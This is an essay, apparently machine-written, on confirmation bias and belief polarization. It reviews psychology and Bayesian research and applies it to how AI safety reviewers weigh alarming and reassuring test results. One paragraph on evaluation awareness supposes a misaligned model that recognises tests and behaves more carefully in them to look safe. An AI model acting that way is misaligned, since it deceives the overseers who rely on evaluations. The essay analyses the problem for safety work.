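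When people receive evidence on only one side, their views sometimes don't change. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its antithesis* (2010), 187 undergraduates read information either for or against the death penalty. Those who had opposed it became significantly less opposed, while those who had favoured it did not change significantly. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, supporters moved further from their original position than opponents did. The two studies differ on which side moved less, but unwelcome information did not harden either side's average view in either study.

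### Strong views and hostile arguments

Defenders of the 1979 finding can reply that these participants may not have cared enough. Taber and Lodge argued that experiments fail to find polarization when the material is too mild to provoke people, and they did find it after showing students impassioned arguments from real interest groups.

Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, addressed this challenge in five experiments. They asked each participant to name a political issue they cared about deeply, then used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments about that person's position. The views were very firm, and in the first experiment 71% of participants gave their certainty the highest possible score.

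Disconfirmation bias appeared as expected. Participants in the first experiment spent about 5% less time on arguments they agreed with, and they disparaged 25% of the arguments against their position, compared with 9% of those in favour. In the second, the gap between their ratings of welcome and unwelcome arguments was wider for an issue they cared about than for one they didn't. But their positions didn't harden in either experiment, even when the instructions encouraged them to think about what the arguments meant to them rather than whether the arguments were true. In the third, a passionate but civil rebuttal weakened participants' positions by half a point on a seven-point scale.

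The outcome changed when Velez and Liu asked for emotional attacks on what the person had said. One such argument told a supporter of free college to "stop expecting handouts". People who read these attacks became more willing to make sacrifices for their position and to defend it in public, by just under a fifth of a point on each scale. In the last experiment, Velez and Liu compared hostile and civil arguments directly. The hostile arguments again made people's positions more extreme but did not affect their willingness to defend them. People who read the civil arguments became less willing to defend their positions.

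Other research on hostile settings finds weaker persuasion more often than reversal. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* states its main finding in its title, and *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few boomerang effects when people read news sites from the far end of the opposing camp. A technical report on a model's test results does not resemble the attacks that Velez and Liu used. An argument between a safety team and colleagues who accuse it of wrecking a launch might be closer.

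### Why skewed ratings need not drive people apart

People can mark down unwelcome evidence without becoming more extreme. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) offers an explanation based on a model of arguments about energy policy, in which a person's attitude becomes more extreme only if their bias is strong enough.

In Coppock's theory, people take a weighted average of what they already thought and what they have just learned. Suppose a reviewer rates a model's safety at 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, then reads a reassuring study that points to 7 and an alarming one that points to 1. If she gives half the weight to her earlier view and a quarter to each study, she ends at 5. If she keeps half the weight on her earlier view but gives the reassuring study twice the weight of the alarming one, she ends at 5.5. Her assessment is biased, but she is still less confident in the model's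 safety than before. To finish above 6, she would have to give the reassuring study more than five times the weight of the alarming one.

If a reviewer reasons with likelihood ratios, two equally strong results that point in opposite directions cancel out, so discounting the alarming one at all will make her surer that the model is safe. Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate of danger, gives the reassuring result its full likelihood ratio of 1/4, and treats an alarming result with a ratio of 4 as if it were 2. She ends at about 5%. The randomized experiments show little sign of this, but they measured attitudes on short scales, and a shift from 10% to 5% could easily go undetected on a seven-point scale.

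### What survives for a safety team

Members of a safety team are likely to rate evidence in line with their existing views. The effect has appeared across many topics, in students and in the wider public, and in experiments where the information differed only in which side it favored. It can do harm even if the reviewer's own opinion changes as the evidence warrants. A draft assessment that calls an alarming trial badly designed may mislead its author less than the executives who rely on it.

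There is much less reason to expect reviewers to become more confident that a model is safe after seeing signs that it is dangerous. The experiments suggest that a single alarming result will raise a reviewer's estimate of the danger, though perhaps by less than it should. This prediction is weaker for a balanced set of results, for a team in a bitter dispute, and for any one person rather than the average reviewer. It is also inferred from experiments on people who had no product to release.

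The gap between reported and measured change also matters for developers' publications. Anthropic said it was less confident about Mythos Preview than about earlier models, which is the kind of self-report that misled researchers about polarization. But Anthropic reported lower confidence, while participants in these experiments tended to say they had become more convinced when they had not. Estimates written down before and after the tests would be better evidence than either kind of statement.

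## When is it reasonable to doubt evidence that contradicts a prior view?

People are sometimes right to discount a study that contradicts their view. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, imagine a manager who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen co-workers and concluded that the employee is bad at his job. Another co-worker then says he is very capable. The manager has no reason to think this person less reliable than the other twelve, but should still suspect that this person is a poor judge of work or saw the employee on an unusually good day.

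Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted in 1979 that it can be reasonable to doubt evidence that contradicts a prior view. They thought it sensible to be sceptical about reports of virgin births and herbal cures for cancer, and had "no real quarrel" with people who give more credit to studies that fit their expectations. They objected to their subjects then using "evidence already processed in a biased manner" to strengthen the belief that had prompted the doubt.

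### One alarming test and two reviewers

Reviewer A thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Reviewer B thinks there is a 60% chance. Both think a new test has a 70% chance of being sound. A sound test comes out positive 90% of the time if the model has the capability and 10% of the time if it doesn't. An unsound test comes out positive 50% of the time whether or not the model has the capability.

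Allowing for the chance that the test is unsound, the probability of a positive result is:

- 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 if the model has the capability
- 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 if it does not

The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, for both reviewers. A positive test raises A's estimate of danger from 10% to 28% and B's from 60% to 84%.

The result should also change how much each reviewer trusts the test. For A, the chance that the test was sound and gave a positive result was 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.126, and the overall chance of a positive result was 0.276. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.46, so A should now think the test is probably unsound. The same calculation for B gives 0.73, slightly above the original 0.70. The same result therefore correctly makes A more suspicious of the test and B slightly less.

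Now a second, independent test of the same quality comes out negative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.22/0.78, which exactly cancels the first result.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of danger at the start | 10% | 60% |
| After the positive result | 28% | 84% |
| After the negative result as well | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the positive test was sound, given both results | 37% | 61% |
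| Chance that the negative test was sound, given both results | 76% | 51% |

Each reviewer rates the test whose result fit their prior view more highly. An experimenter who asked them to rate both tests would find the same skew as in 1979, even though neither reviewer has made a mistake. Skewed ratings alone therefore can't show that a reviewer is biased, or that the reviewer is right, because the doubt is only as justified as the prior behind it. A has good reason to suspect the positive test if her 10% came from careful earlier work, but little reason if it came from habit, even though the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

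### Counting the same doubt twice

Suppose A uses her original 10% to judge how likely each test is to be sound. She gets 46% for the positive test and 79% for the negative one. She then weighs the two results again, using these figures instead of the 70% she started with.

The positive result now has a likelihood ratio of only 2.2, and the negative one 1/4.5 instead of 1/3.5. Together they cut her estimate of danger from 10% to about 5%. If B does the same, he gives the positive test 73% and the negative test 66%, and his estimate rises from 60% to about 64%. The gap between them has grown from 50 percentage points to 59, even though the evidence was perfectly balanced.

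A thought poorly of the positive test because she already thought danger unlikely, so she can't then treat that low opinion as a new reason to think danger unlikely. Doing so would count her 10% prior twice, first to grade the tests and then as the starting point for weighing them.

This error could look reasonable in a written review. A reviewer might write that an alarming result is probably an artefact, given what the team knows about the model, and that the remaining evidence indicates low risk. If the team's knowledge comes from that remaining evidence, the reviewer has used it twice, once to discount the alarming result and once to conclude that the risk is low.

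A would be justified in discounting the positive test if she had learned something new about it. Suppose she discovers that a software fault made its result random. Only the negative result now counts, so she should lower her estimate to 3%. This drop is justified, even though it is bigger than the one the double counting produced. A reader who sees only that her estimate fell needs to know why she doubted the test to tell whether she double counted or learned of a fault.

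Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, formally model a closely related error, which they call "double updating". People in the model first interpret each ambiguous piece of evidence in light of their current belief, then update on that interpretation. In the model, this leads to confirmation bias and can move the beliefs of people who have seen identical information further apart.

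### Unconvincing evidence should still count

Gerber and Green make the general case that skewed ratings are compatible with sound reasoning. In their model, a person's best guess is μ, with variance σ₀² showing how unsure they are. New evidence points to the value x, with variance σ₁² showing how imprecise it is. The new best guess is:

μ + (x − μ) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so the guess always moves towards the evidence. If x is far from the person's updated guess, they can reasonably call the evidence unconvincing, even though it has changed their guess. On this account, a reviewer can reasonably say that an alarming test is probably wrong, but she can't say that it hasn't changed her estimate at all unless she is certain the test is worthless.

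Gerber and Green therefore defend biased assimilation but not polarization, which they think sound reasoners would show only in unusual circumstances. This can happen when people judge the same facts by different criteria. If one study shows that executions deter murder and another shows that courts sometimes execute innocent people, two readers may accept both and still move further apart on whether to keep the death penalty. Safety reviewers could likewise move apart on whether to release a model if one worries more about delay, but they should not move apart on whether the model has the capability.

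Gerber and Green looked at approval of American presidents from 1953 to 1988 to show that people outside the laboratory learn in roughly this way. Yearly changes in approval among Democrats and among Republicans had a correlation of 0.77, and bad news for a president lowered his approval among his own party's supporters about as much as Gerber and Green's model of unbiased learning implied.

Partisans' approval ratings rise and fall together, which is good evidence that partisans don't ignore bad news but weaker evidence that they weigh it fairly. Under Gerber and Green's formula, people who start further from the evidence should move further, so the ratings of two equally uncertain people who keep seeing the same reports should also converge. Gerber and Green could reply that approval also reflects what people want from a president, which could keep the parties apart indefinitely. In that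 case, though, approval ratings are a poor test of how people learn about facts.

### Looking harder for flaws

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends something closer to disconfirmation bias. *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) begins with a dogmatist who reasons that since his belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignores it. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable. He also thinks people in the polarization experiments don't do this, since they pay more attention to unwelcome evidence.

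He illustrates the difference with Cebes, who doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument only because he thinks the conclusion is false. In the other, his disbelief makes him examine the argument unusually closely, and he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He then rejects the argument because of that flaw, which would be just as good a reason if someone who believed in immortal souls had found it.

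Kelly extends this point to explanations. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends partly on which other explanations a person knows about. A reviewer who dislikes an alarming score may think of a rival explanation, such as contamination, that nobody else had considered. If it is plausible, she can reasonably be less alarmed. Kelly points out that scientists spend far more effort explaining anomalies than results their theory already predicts, and few people would call that irrational.

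He also proposes a test for unreasonable doubt, which is that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. Take a reviewer who starts at 50% and sees the two tests from the worked example. The positive result takes her to 78%. If she then gives the negative result less weight because it conflicts with her new view, she ends at 57%. If the negative result had come first, she would have ended at 43%, so the order of the results determines which way she leans.

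The order test does not catch every error. Reviewer A judged both tests from her original 10%, so she would have ended at 5% in either order. The order test also raises a problem for Kelly's own position, as he recognises, because people who search for rival explanations only when evidence is unwelcome will reach different conclusions depending on what they saw first. He answers that such people no longer have the same evidence in the broad sense, because each knows of explanations the other has not thought of.

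*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) observes that Kelly reaches his favourable view of selective scrutiny by comparing it with dogmatism, which is a low standard. A reviewer who has scrutinised the evidence on only one side knows that she has done so, and she should take that into account.

Suppose there are ten studies of a model, five alarming and five reassuring. Each has a 40% chance of a hidden flaw that makes its result a coin toss, and a sound study has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of its conclusion. A reviewer who expects the model to be safe checks only the five alarming studies, thoroughly enough to find any flaw, and correctly throws out two. If she treats the other eight as sound, she will weigh five reassuring studies against three alarming ones and conclude that the evidence favours safety by 81 to 1.

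But she has not checked the reassuring studies, and some of them are probably flawed too. Allowing for that, each reassuring study has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.8. The three alarming studies that passed a thorough check keep their full ratio of 9. With these ratios, the evidence favours danger by nearly 4 to 1, so her conclusion was badly wrong even though every objection she raised was correct. The same error can occur when a lab follows up only with the staff whose survey answers were alarming.

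Kelly is right that a real flaw in evidence weakens it, no matter who finds the flaw or why. But finding real flaws on one side does not justify someone's overall conclusion if they took the other side at face value.

### When the same evidence can push people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, go further than Gerber and Green and argue that sound reasoners can polarize. Suppose two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the opposite. They agree about chess and about the board, but what they infer about the players also depends on who they think is playing white.

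Jern and colleagues apply this to the 1979 experiment. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks most experts believe it doesn't. She also thinks that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way. When she reads one study on each side, she can attribute the unwelcome one to the experts' bias. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, her confidence rises to about 88%. Bob holds the opposite views, and his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to about 12%.

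They don't claim that the 1979 subjects reasoned this way, only that the published results can't rule it out. A safety reviewer might reason this way, though. If she believes that a model is dangerous, and that most evaluators expect it to be safe and tend to find what they expect, mixed evidence could make her more worried without any error in her reasoning. The weak point would be her belief about evaluators, which colleagues could ask her to support.

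Benoît and Dubra (2019, *Apparent Bias*) point out that this explains why two people might move apart, but not why whole groups do. If people's opinions about the third fact were unrelated to their opinions about the main question, as many pairs of people would converge as diverge. They suggest that these opinions are related because people have seen similar evidence before.

Benoît and Dubra's main example is a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, whose subjects read about a false alarm that briefly put American nuclear forces on heightened alert. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, and opponents became more convinced that it was not. Some people care most that the warning system failed, while others care most that the safeguards worked. Most of the subjects already knew of the incident, and Benoît and Dubra suggest that the subjects' views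 about failures and safeguards had already made them supporters or opponents. More evidence of the same type would then push them further in the same direction.

Reviewers of AI models could divide in a similar way, even if none of them is protecting an opinion. If one reviewer distrusts a model because she relies on automated tests, and another trusts it because he relies on human trials, they will tend to disagree more whenever a new test suggests the model is unsafe and a new trial suggests it is safe.

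Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts that groups will not polarize over an unfamiliar type of evidence, and that people with strong opinions will polarize most. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, finds mixed support for these predictions in existing experiments. Miller and colleagues found no polarization over affirmative action when the arguments seemed new to their subjects, as the theory predicts, but Kuhn and Lao found that strength of opinion made no difference.

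Benoît and Dubra also prove that, in their model, shared evidence can push two sound reasoners apart only if its meaning reverses depending on the third fact or it is itself strong evidence about that fact. The test in the worked example meets neither condition. Whether or not the test is sound, a dangerous model is at least as likely as a safe one to produce a positive result, so a positive result can't reasonably make anyone less worried.

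Because of evaluation awareness, the same evidence about misalignment can reasonably move two reviewers in opposite directions. Suppose that a model that can't recognise tests behaves perfectly in 90% of them if it is well aligned and 40% if it is misaligned. If it can recognise tests, a well-aligned model still makes occasional mistakes and behaves perfectly in 90% of them, but a misaligned one is more careful and does so in 99%. For a reviewer who starts with a 10% estimate of misalignment and is sure the model can't recognise tests, a perfect result on one test lowers the estimate to about 5%. For a colleague who starts at 60% and is sure it can, the same result raises the estimate to about 62%. The two should look for evidence on whether the model recognises tests instead of arguing about the result.

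### Do people polarize for these reasons?

Jern and colleagues tested their account on 417 people, who judged which of two classes of disease a patient had. Participants saw a chart of how common each of four diseases was, then two contradictory test results. In one version, one result indicated the most common disease and the other indicated the rarest. The result for the rarest disease was probably false, so people should have become more confident in their first diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% did become more confident, compared with 22% in a version where the results were uninformative. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident.

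Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. Again, more people became surer when the evidence justified it (45%) than when it did not (31%), but on average their confidence rose no more than in the uninformative version. In a second study, with 1,206 people, half were told that one of the possible answers would raise their taxes, but this made no significant difference to how they changed their minds.

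People respond to the structure of a problem roughly as Jern and colleagues predict, but when polarizing is correct, they polarize less than they should. This makes it harder to assume that a group that hardens its position after mixed evidence is reasoning well. It also fits with other studies, which have generally failed to find polarization in measured attitudes, so Benoît and Dubra have less to explain than they suppose.

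These defences also have a limit. A sound reasoner's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Reviewer A expected a 28% chance of a positive result, which would raise her estimate to 28%, and a 72% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 3%. The weighted average is 10%, her starting estimate. If she could predict that a test would leave her more reassured on average, she should already be more reassured.

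The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks most people are wrong to blame polarization on irrationality, but in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* he argues that standard models of sound reasoning can't explain polarization that people can predict. His *Rational Polarization* (2023) makes this argument against both Jern and colleagues and Benoît and Dubra.

Alice does not break the rule in the death-penalty example, because although one study on each side makes her surer, two studies against deterrence would have lowered her confidence from 80% to about 54%. A reviewer who expects to be more convinced after an evaluation, whatever it finds, does break it. Jern and colleagues compare this to a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

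### Signs that separate doubt from bias

A reader of a safety review can't see the reviewer's motives and usually can't check the prior. Several things are easier to observe:

1. The reviewer applies each objection in both directions. If twelve participants are too few for an alarming trial, they are also too few for a reassuring one of the same design.
2. Staff looked for flaws equally hard on both sides. If they had time to recheck only some results, they chose them for a reason other than the conclusion, or made allowance for flaws in the results they left alone.
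3. The doubt rests on a fault in the test that someone with the opposite view would also accept. "The answers were in the training data" meets this standard. "The result is implausible" does not, and a reviewer who relies on it should not also count the doubt as new evidence for her position.
4. The doubtful result still has some effect. If a test might be sound, an alarming result should raise the estimate of danger at least a little before other evidence brings it down.
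5. Where the meaning of a result depends on something else, such as whether the model recognises tests, the reviewer took a position on that before seeing the result. Plous found that people who stressed safeguards became more confident in nuclear deterrence, but this could mean that their view of safeguards shaped their opinion or that their opinion shaped their view of safeguards.
6. Over many reviews, the changes of estimate average out to about zero.

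Judging the last sign requires looking at the size of the changes as well as their direction. If a well-calibrated reviewer starts at 10%, her estimate should usually fall by about 7 points and occasionally rise by about 18. If she used the test from the worked example on four unrelated models, there would be a more than 25% chance that her estimate would fall for all four. A short run of reassuring conclusions is therefore weak evidence of bias.

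## Do experts weigh mixed evidence in the same way?

The students in the 1979 experiment lost nothing if they misjudged a study. People who assess evidence for a living have training, a reputation to protect and often a formal duty to be fair, any of which might make them more even-handed. Several experimenters have tested this, usually by showing professionals versions of the same study with different results.

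### Journal referees

Peer review is closer to a safety review than the students' task was, because specialists look for faults in a manuscript and recommend whether a journal should publish it. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 people who had refereed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*. He received 67 reviews, and few referees suspected that the manuscript was fake.

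The journal promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for good work. Critics argued that rewards can backfire, because a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles when the prizes stop. Behaviourists mostly denied this. Mahoney's manuscript described an invented experiment on the question, and every referee read the same introduction and method. One group then saw results in which the rewarded children stayed keen on puzzles, which suited the behaviourists. Another saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so the rewards seemed to have backfired. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against the behaviourist view.

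These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Results the referee saw | Relevance of topic | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Unwelcome | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| None | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous, welcome interpretation | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous, unwelcome interpretation | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

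Referees agreed that the topic mattered, whatever results they saw. But they rated the method 1.8 points lower when it produced an unwelcome result, a difference that is barely statistically significant. One referee who saw welcome results called the manuscript "a very fine study". Another, who saw unwelcome results, wrote that it had so many problems it was "difficult to decide where to begin".

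The ambiguous results did worst. Referees mostly wanted to reject them, and it made no significant difference which side the discussion took. So these experts marked down mixed results in general, whereas the 1979 finding might suggest that they would split over them. A journal can reject a muddled study and wait for a clearer one, but a safety team often can't, because the company has to decide whether to release the model on the evidence it has.

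Mahoney's manuscript also contained a typing error. The method section described dividing eight children equally into three groups, which is impossible, and the results listed twelve children. Of the referees who saw unwelcome results, 10 out of 14 correctly pointed out the problem, compared with 3 out of 12 of those who saw welcome results.

Among the referees who saw no results, 5 out of 14 noticed the error. This suggests that unwelcome results increased scrutiny more than welcome results reduced it. But the comparison is rough. Referees who saw no results had one clue to the error instead of two, and the two groups that saw ambiguous results noticed it at quite different rates (54% and 29%), so chance could explain much of the variation.

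Another weakness of the experiment is that Mahoney inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for and did not recruit any critics of behaviourism for comparison. A referee with good reason to expect the opposite result could fairly trust the method less after seeing the data, as Reviewer A did with the alarming test. But that referee should still check the numbers in a version whose result they welcome before recommending it.

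The referees also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their ratings of the method scored 0.03, although they had predicted 0.69. Their recommendations scored 0.30, against a prediction of 0.72. Much of each review therefore depended on who wrote it. A company that relies on one expert's reading of a test would not discover such disagreement, and the expert would probably overestimate how many colleagues would agree.

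Reviewers can also favour a type of result regardless of what they believe. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a clinical trial. The versions differed only in whether the treatment worked or made no difference. Those who read the no-difference version found more errors, scored its methods lower and were less likely to recommend it. Discover reports that a later field experiment with reviewers of conference abstracts found a smaller bias than earlier studies of this kind generally had.

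This preference could make a safety review more cautious. When a company tests whether a model helps volunteers plan an attack, finding no difference is the reassuring result. Reviewers who instinctively look for flaws in trials that find no difference would judge such a trial more harshly, even if they hoped the model was safe.

### Scientists on opposite sides

Unlike Mahoney, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler recruited both sides of a dispute. In an experiment published in 1993, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists, who study claims of telepathy and similar powers, and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. Each evaluated an invented telepathy experiment in which a sender tries to transmit information to a receiver. Koehler varied both the result and the quality of the experiment. The better version had sounder randomisation, better separation between sender and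 receiver, and judges who did not know the right answer.

Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave higher ratings to experiments that supported their views, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013), a blog post about Koehler's paper. An experiment's result affected the sceptics' ratings slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. Koehler found a similar preference among graduate students in science. He concluded that scientists tend to assume a study with a welcome result was done properly, and become suspicious when the result is unwelcome.

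The written comments did not match the ratings. Sceptics' ratings depended more on the result than parapsychologists' ratings did. But in their comments, sceptics criticised the badly designed experiment more than the well-designed one, as they should have, while parapsychologists criticised both equally. Ersby suggests that the sceptics gave low marks they could not justify in detail.

Sceptics with good reasons to think telepathy unlikely could fairly give a positive result a low mark without naming a fault. But when a safety reviewer grades an alarming test much lower than a reassuring one without listing more faults in it, the lower grade probably comes from her prior beliefs, and she should say so.

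In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with backgrounds in psychology rated nearly identical summaries of a study, one about parapsychology and one about neuroscience. The more a participant believed in parapsychological phenomena, the better they rated the parapsychology summary. Scientists show the same tendency with more ordinary material. Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, showed 623 biology researchers graphs of ambiguous data and changed only the labels, to test whether researchers see a stronger relationship when they expect one. They concluded that researchers rely on error-prone shortcuts and need better training in data analysis.

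Neither of these compares experts with beginners, but Doebel and Hassani (2023) did in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*. Graduate students and faculty in psychology could tell when an experiment's results were weak, while undergraduates could not. But the psychologists' beliefs about the hypothesis influenced their evaluations more than the undergraduates' beliefs influenced theirs. The study shows that people can get better at judging evidence without getting any fairer, though it is a conference poster and so deserves less weight than the larger experiments.

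### Staff who advise on policy

The World Bank and Britain's former Department for International Development required their staff to be impartial. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 of them. They used a puzzle that the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues had earlier given to the public. In one version, respondents read about places that had or had not raised the minimum wage, and saw this table:

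| | Poorest people's income rose | Poorest people's income fell |
|---|---|---|
| Places that raised the minimum wage | 223 | 75 |
| Places that did not | 107 | 21 |

Incomes rose in only 75% of the places that raised the minimum wage, compared with 84% of the places that did not, so the table counts against raising it, even though the largest number suggests that raising it helped. Other respondents saw the column labels reversed, which makes the table favour raising the minimum wage. A separate group saw the same four numbers in a problem about whether a skin cream cured rashes.

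On the skin cream question, 65% chose the right answer, compared with 45% on the minimum wage question, which is worse than guessing. Banuri and colleagues attribute the drop to bias, but their better evidence comes from a question about whether incomes should be more equal. When the table counted against the minimum wage, people who most wanted equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than people with neutral views. When the table favoured the minimum wage, people who least wanted equality were 7.2 points less likely to read it correctly than the neutral group. Views on equality made no significant difference to answers about skin cream.

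Ideology therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than the 20-point drop suggests. People with neutral views also did badly on the minimum wage problem, and a preference for equality or inequality can't explain that. The two problems also differed in other ways, since one described an experiment on patients and the other a comparison of places.

Training did not remove the bias. Respondents whose highest degree was in economics were about 7 percentage points more likely to be right, and they were more accurate on both problems, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's when the subject changed to the minimum wage. Staff who worked on poverty had no advantage. This suggests that a safety team that hired people who are better at statistics would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be no less one-sided.

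Professionals' views may also affect the evidence they produce. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu, cited by Banuri and colleagues, estimated economists' politics from the language of their earlier papers. These estimates predicted the size of the effects the economists later reported. At an AI company, the staff who judge a test have often helped to design it, so their views could affect both the design and the judgment.

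*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured how far professionals' opinions move, which the evidence above does not. It tested 400 people, most of them recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or headquarters. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each person estimated how much a programme, such as school meals, would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw invented results better or worse than their own estimate, and answered again.

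Vivalt and Coville calculated the weight each person gave to the new results, which is the fraction in Gerber and Green's formula. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the results and 1 if they adopt them completely. People gave about 0.17 more weight to good news than to equally surprising bad news. When Vivalt and Coville counted only weights between 0 and 1, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer significant. Only 55% of answers fell in that range. In the rest, people moved away from the evidence or went past it, though some of this was probably noise from the on-screen sliders.

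Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, though the evidence for this is weaker. When they divided real money among programmes, they did give less to one whose results had wide margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculated that, with both biases, a typical respondent who read six studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader with the same starting view would expect 4.1. The respondent would also be overconfident, which is more worrying. They would be 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when that range should be 3.2 points wide.

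Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, or between these professionals and a sample of online workers, although they could have missed a small difference. The policymakers were, however, more confident than the researchers before they saw any results, even though they knew less about the programmes.

A preference for good news differs from a preference for one's own view. Someone who expected an aid programme to fail could still give extra weight to a result that showed it worked. Likewise, a developer's staff might give too much weight to a reassuring test, even if they had expected the model to be dangerous, if they hoped it was safe. People who joined the company to find dangers may hope for a different result, and we can't learn from experiments on aid programmes what counts as good news for them.

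### Judges

There are two opposite predictions about how judges should behave. One is that they should be more partisan than the general public, if skill in reasoning makes people more partisan. In experiments, the people who are best at careful, analytical reasoning are also the most politically divided on subjects such as climate change and gun control. They seem to use their ability to defend their side. Judges score well on tests of this ability. A sample of 250 American state judges averaged 1.23 on a three-question test, compared with about 0.65 for the general public.

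The other prediction is based on professional judgement, the habit of recognising what kind of problem one faces. A good doctor thinks of a few likely diagnoses before ordering tests, and a strong chess player sees at a glance which positions are promising. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought experienced lawyers had a similar skill, which he called "situation sense". A judge who has it may see a politically charged case as an ordinary problem about the wording of a law.

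Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested these predictions on 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines over climate change, the legalisation of marijuana and other disputes. The researchers gave participants problems about how to interpret a law, and varied a politically sensitive detail that should not have affected the answer.

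One problem asked whether an officer had broken the law by alerting a family-counselling centre. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of the public with egalitarian and individualist values and 53% of those with hierarchical and communitarian values thought the officer had broken the law. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups' answers differed more, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists thought the officer had broken the law. The judges' answers did not depend on their values in this way. Practising lawyers also resisted the bias, but law students were nearly as divided as the public.

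The contrast with law students suggests that experience protects people from bias, or that people who were already less biased are more likely to stay in the profession. The judges' resistance to bias seems limited to legal questions, because the same judges remained divided about climate change. Interpreting a law also differs from weighing evidence, and a sample of 253 judges could be too small to detect a slight bias.

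An earlier experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, in which judges and law students read social science about whether the death penalty deters crime, came closer to the 1979 study. Students' opinions influenced whether they thought a court should admit the research as evidence, but judges' opinions did not. In both groups, though, opinions were related to whether people would let the research decide if the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues point out that this need not be bias, because people can accept the research and still disagree about the constitution, or may know of other studies that outweigh it.

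Still, the judges were even-handed when they had a rule to apply, and their decisions reflected their views when they had to judge how much weight to give the evidence. A safety review involves both kinds of decision. Checking whether a model scored above a threshold set in advance is like ruling on admissibility. Deciding whether the catastrophic risk is low requires weighing the evidence, and experience with the first kind of decision may do little to prevent bias in the second.

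A judge can also be impartial and still misjudge a study. In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), judges read about an expert's research, which was either sound or flawed. Only 17% said they would admit it, and the soundness of the research made no difference. But judges with scientific training rated the sound version higher than untrained judges did, and they gave a lower rating to a study with a confound, an uncontrolled factor that could have produced the result.

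### Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

The professionals in these experiments were not judging AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has brought together people with opposed views about AI risk and observed their attempts to resolve the disagreement. In a tournament it ran in 2022, specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity. Its report *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people in April and May 2023. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later presented the results in a journal.

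In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" group consisted of specialists. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse on a similar scale) by 2100. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and their median was 0.12%. Over about eight weeks, participants spent dozens of hours reading, writing and arguing. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk.

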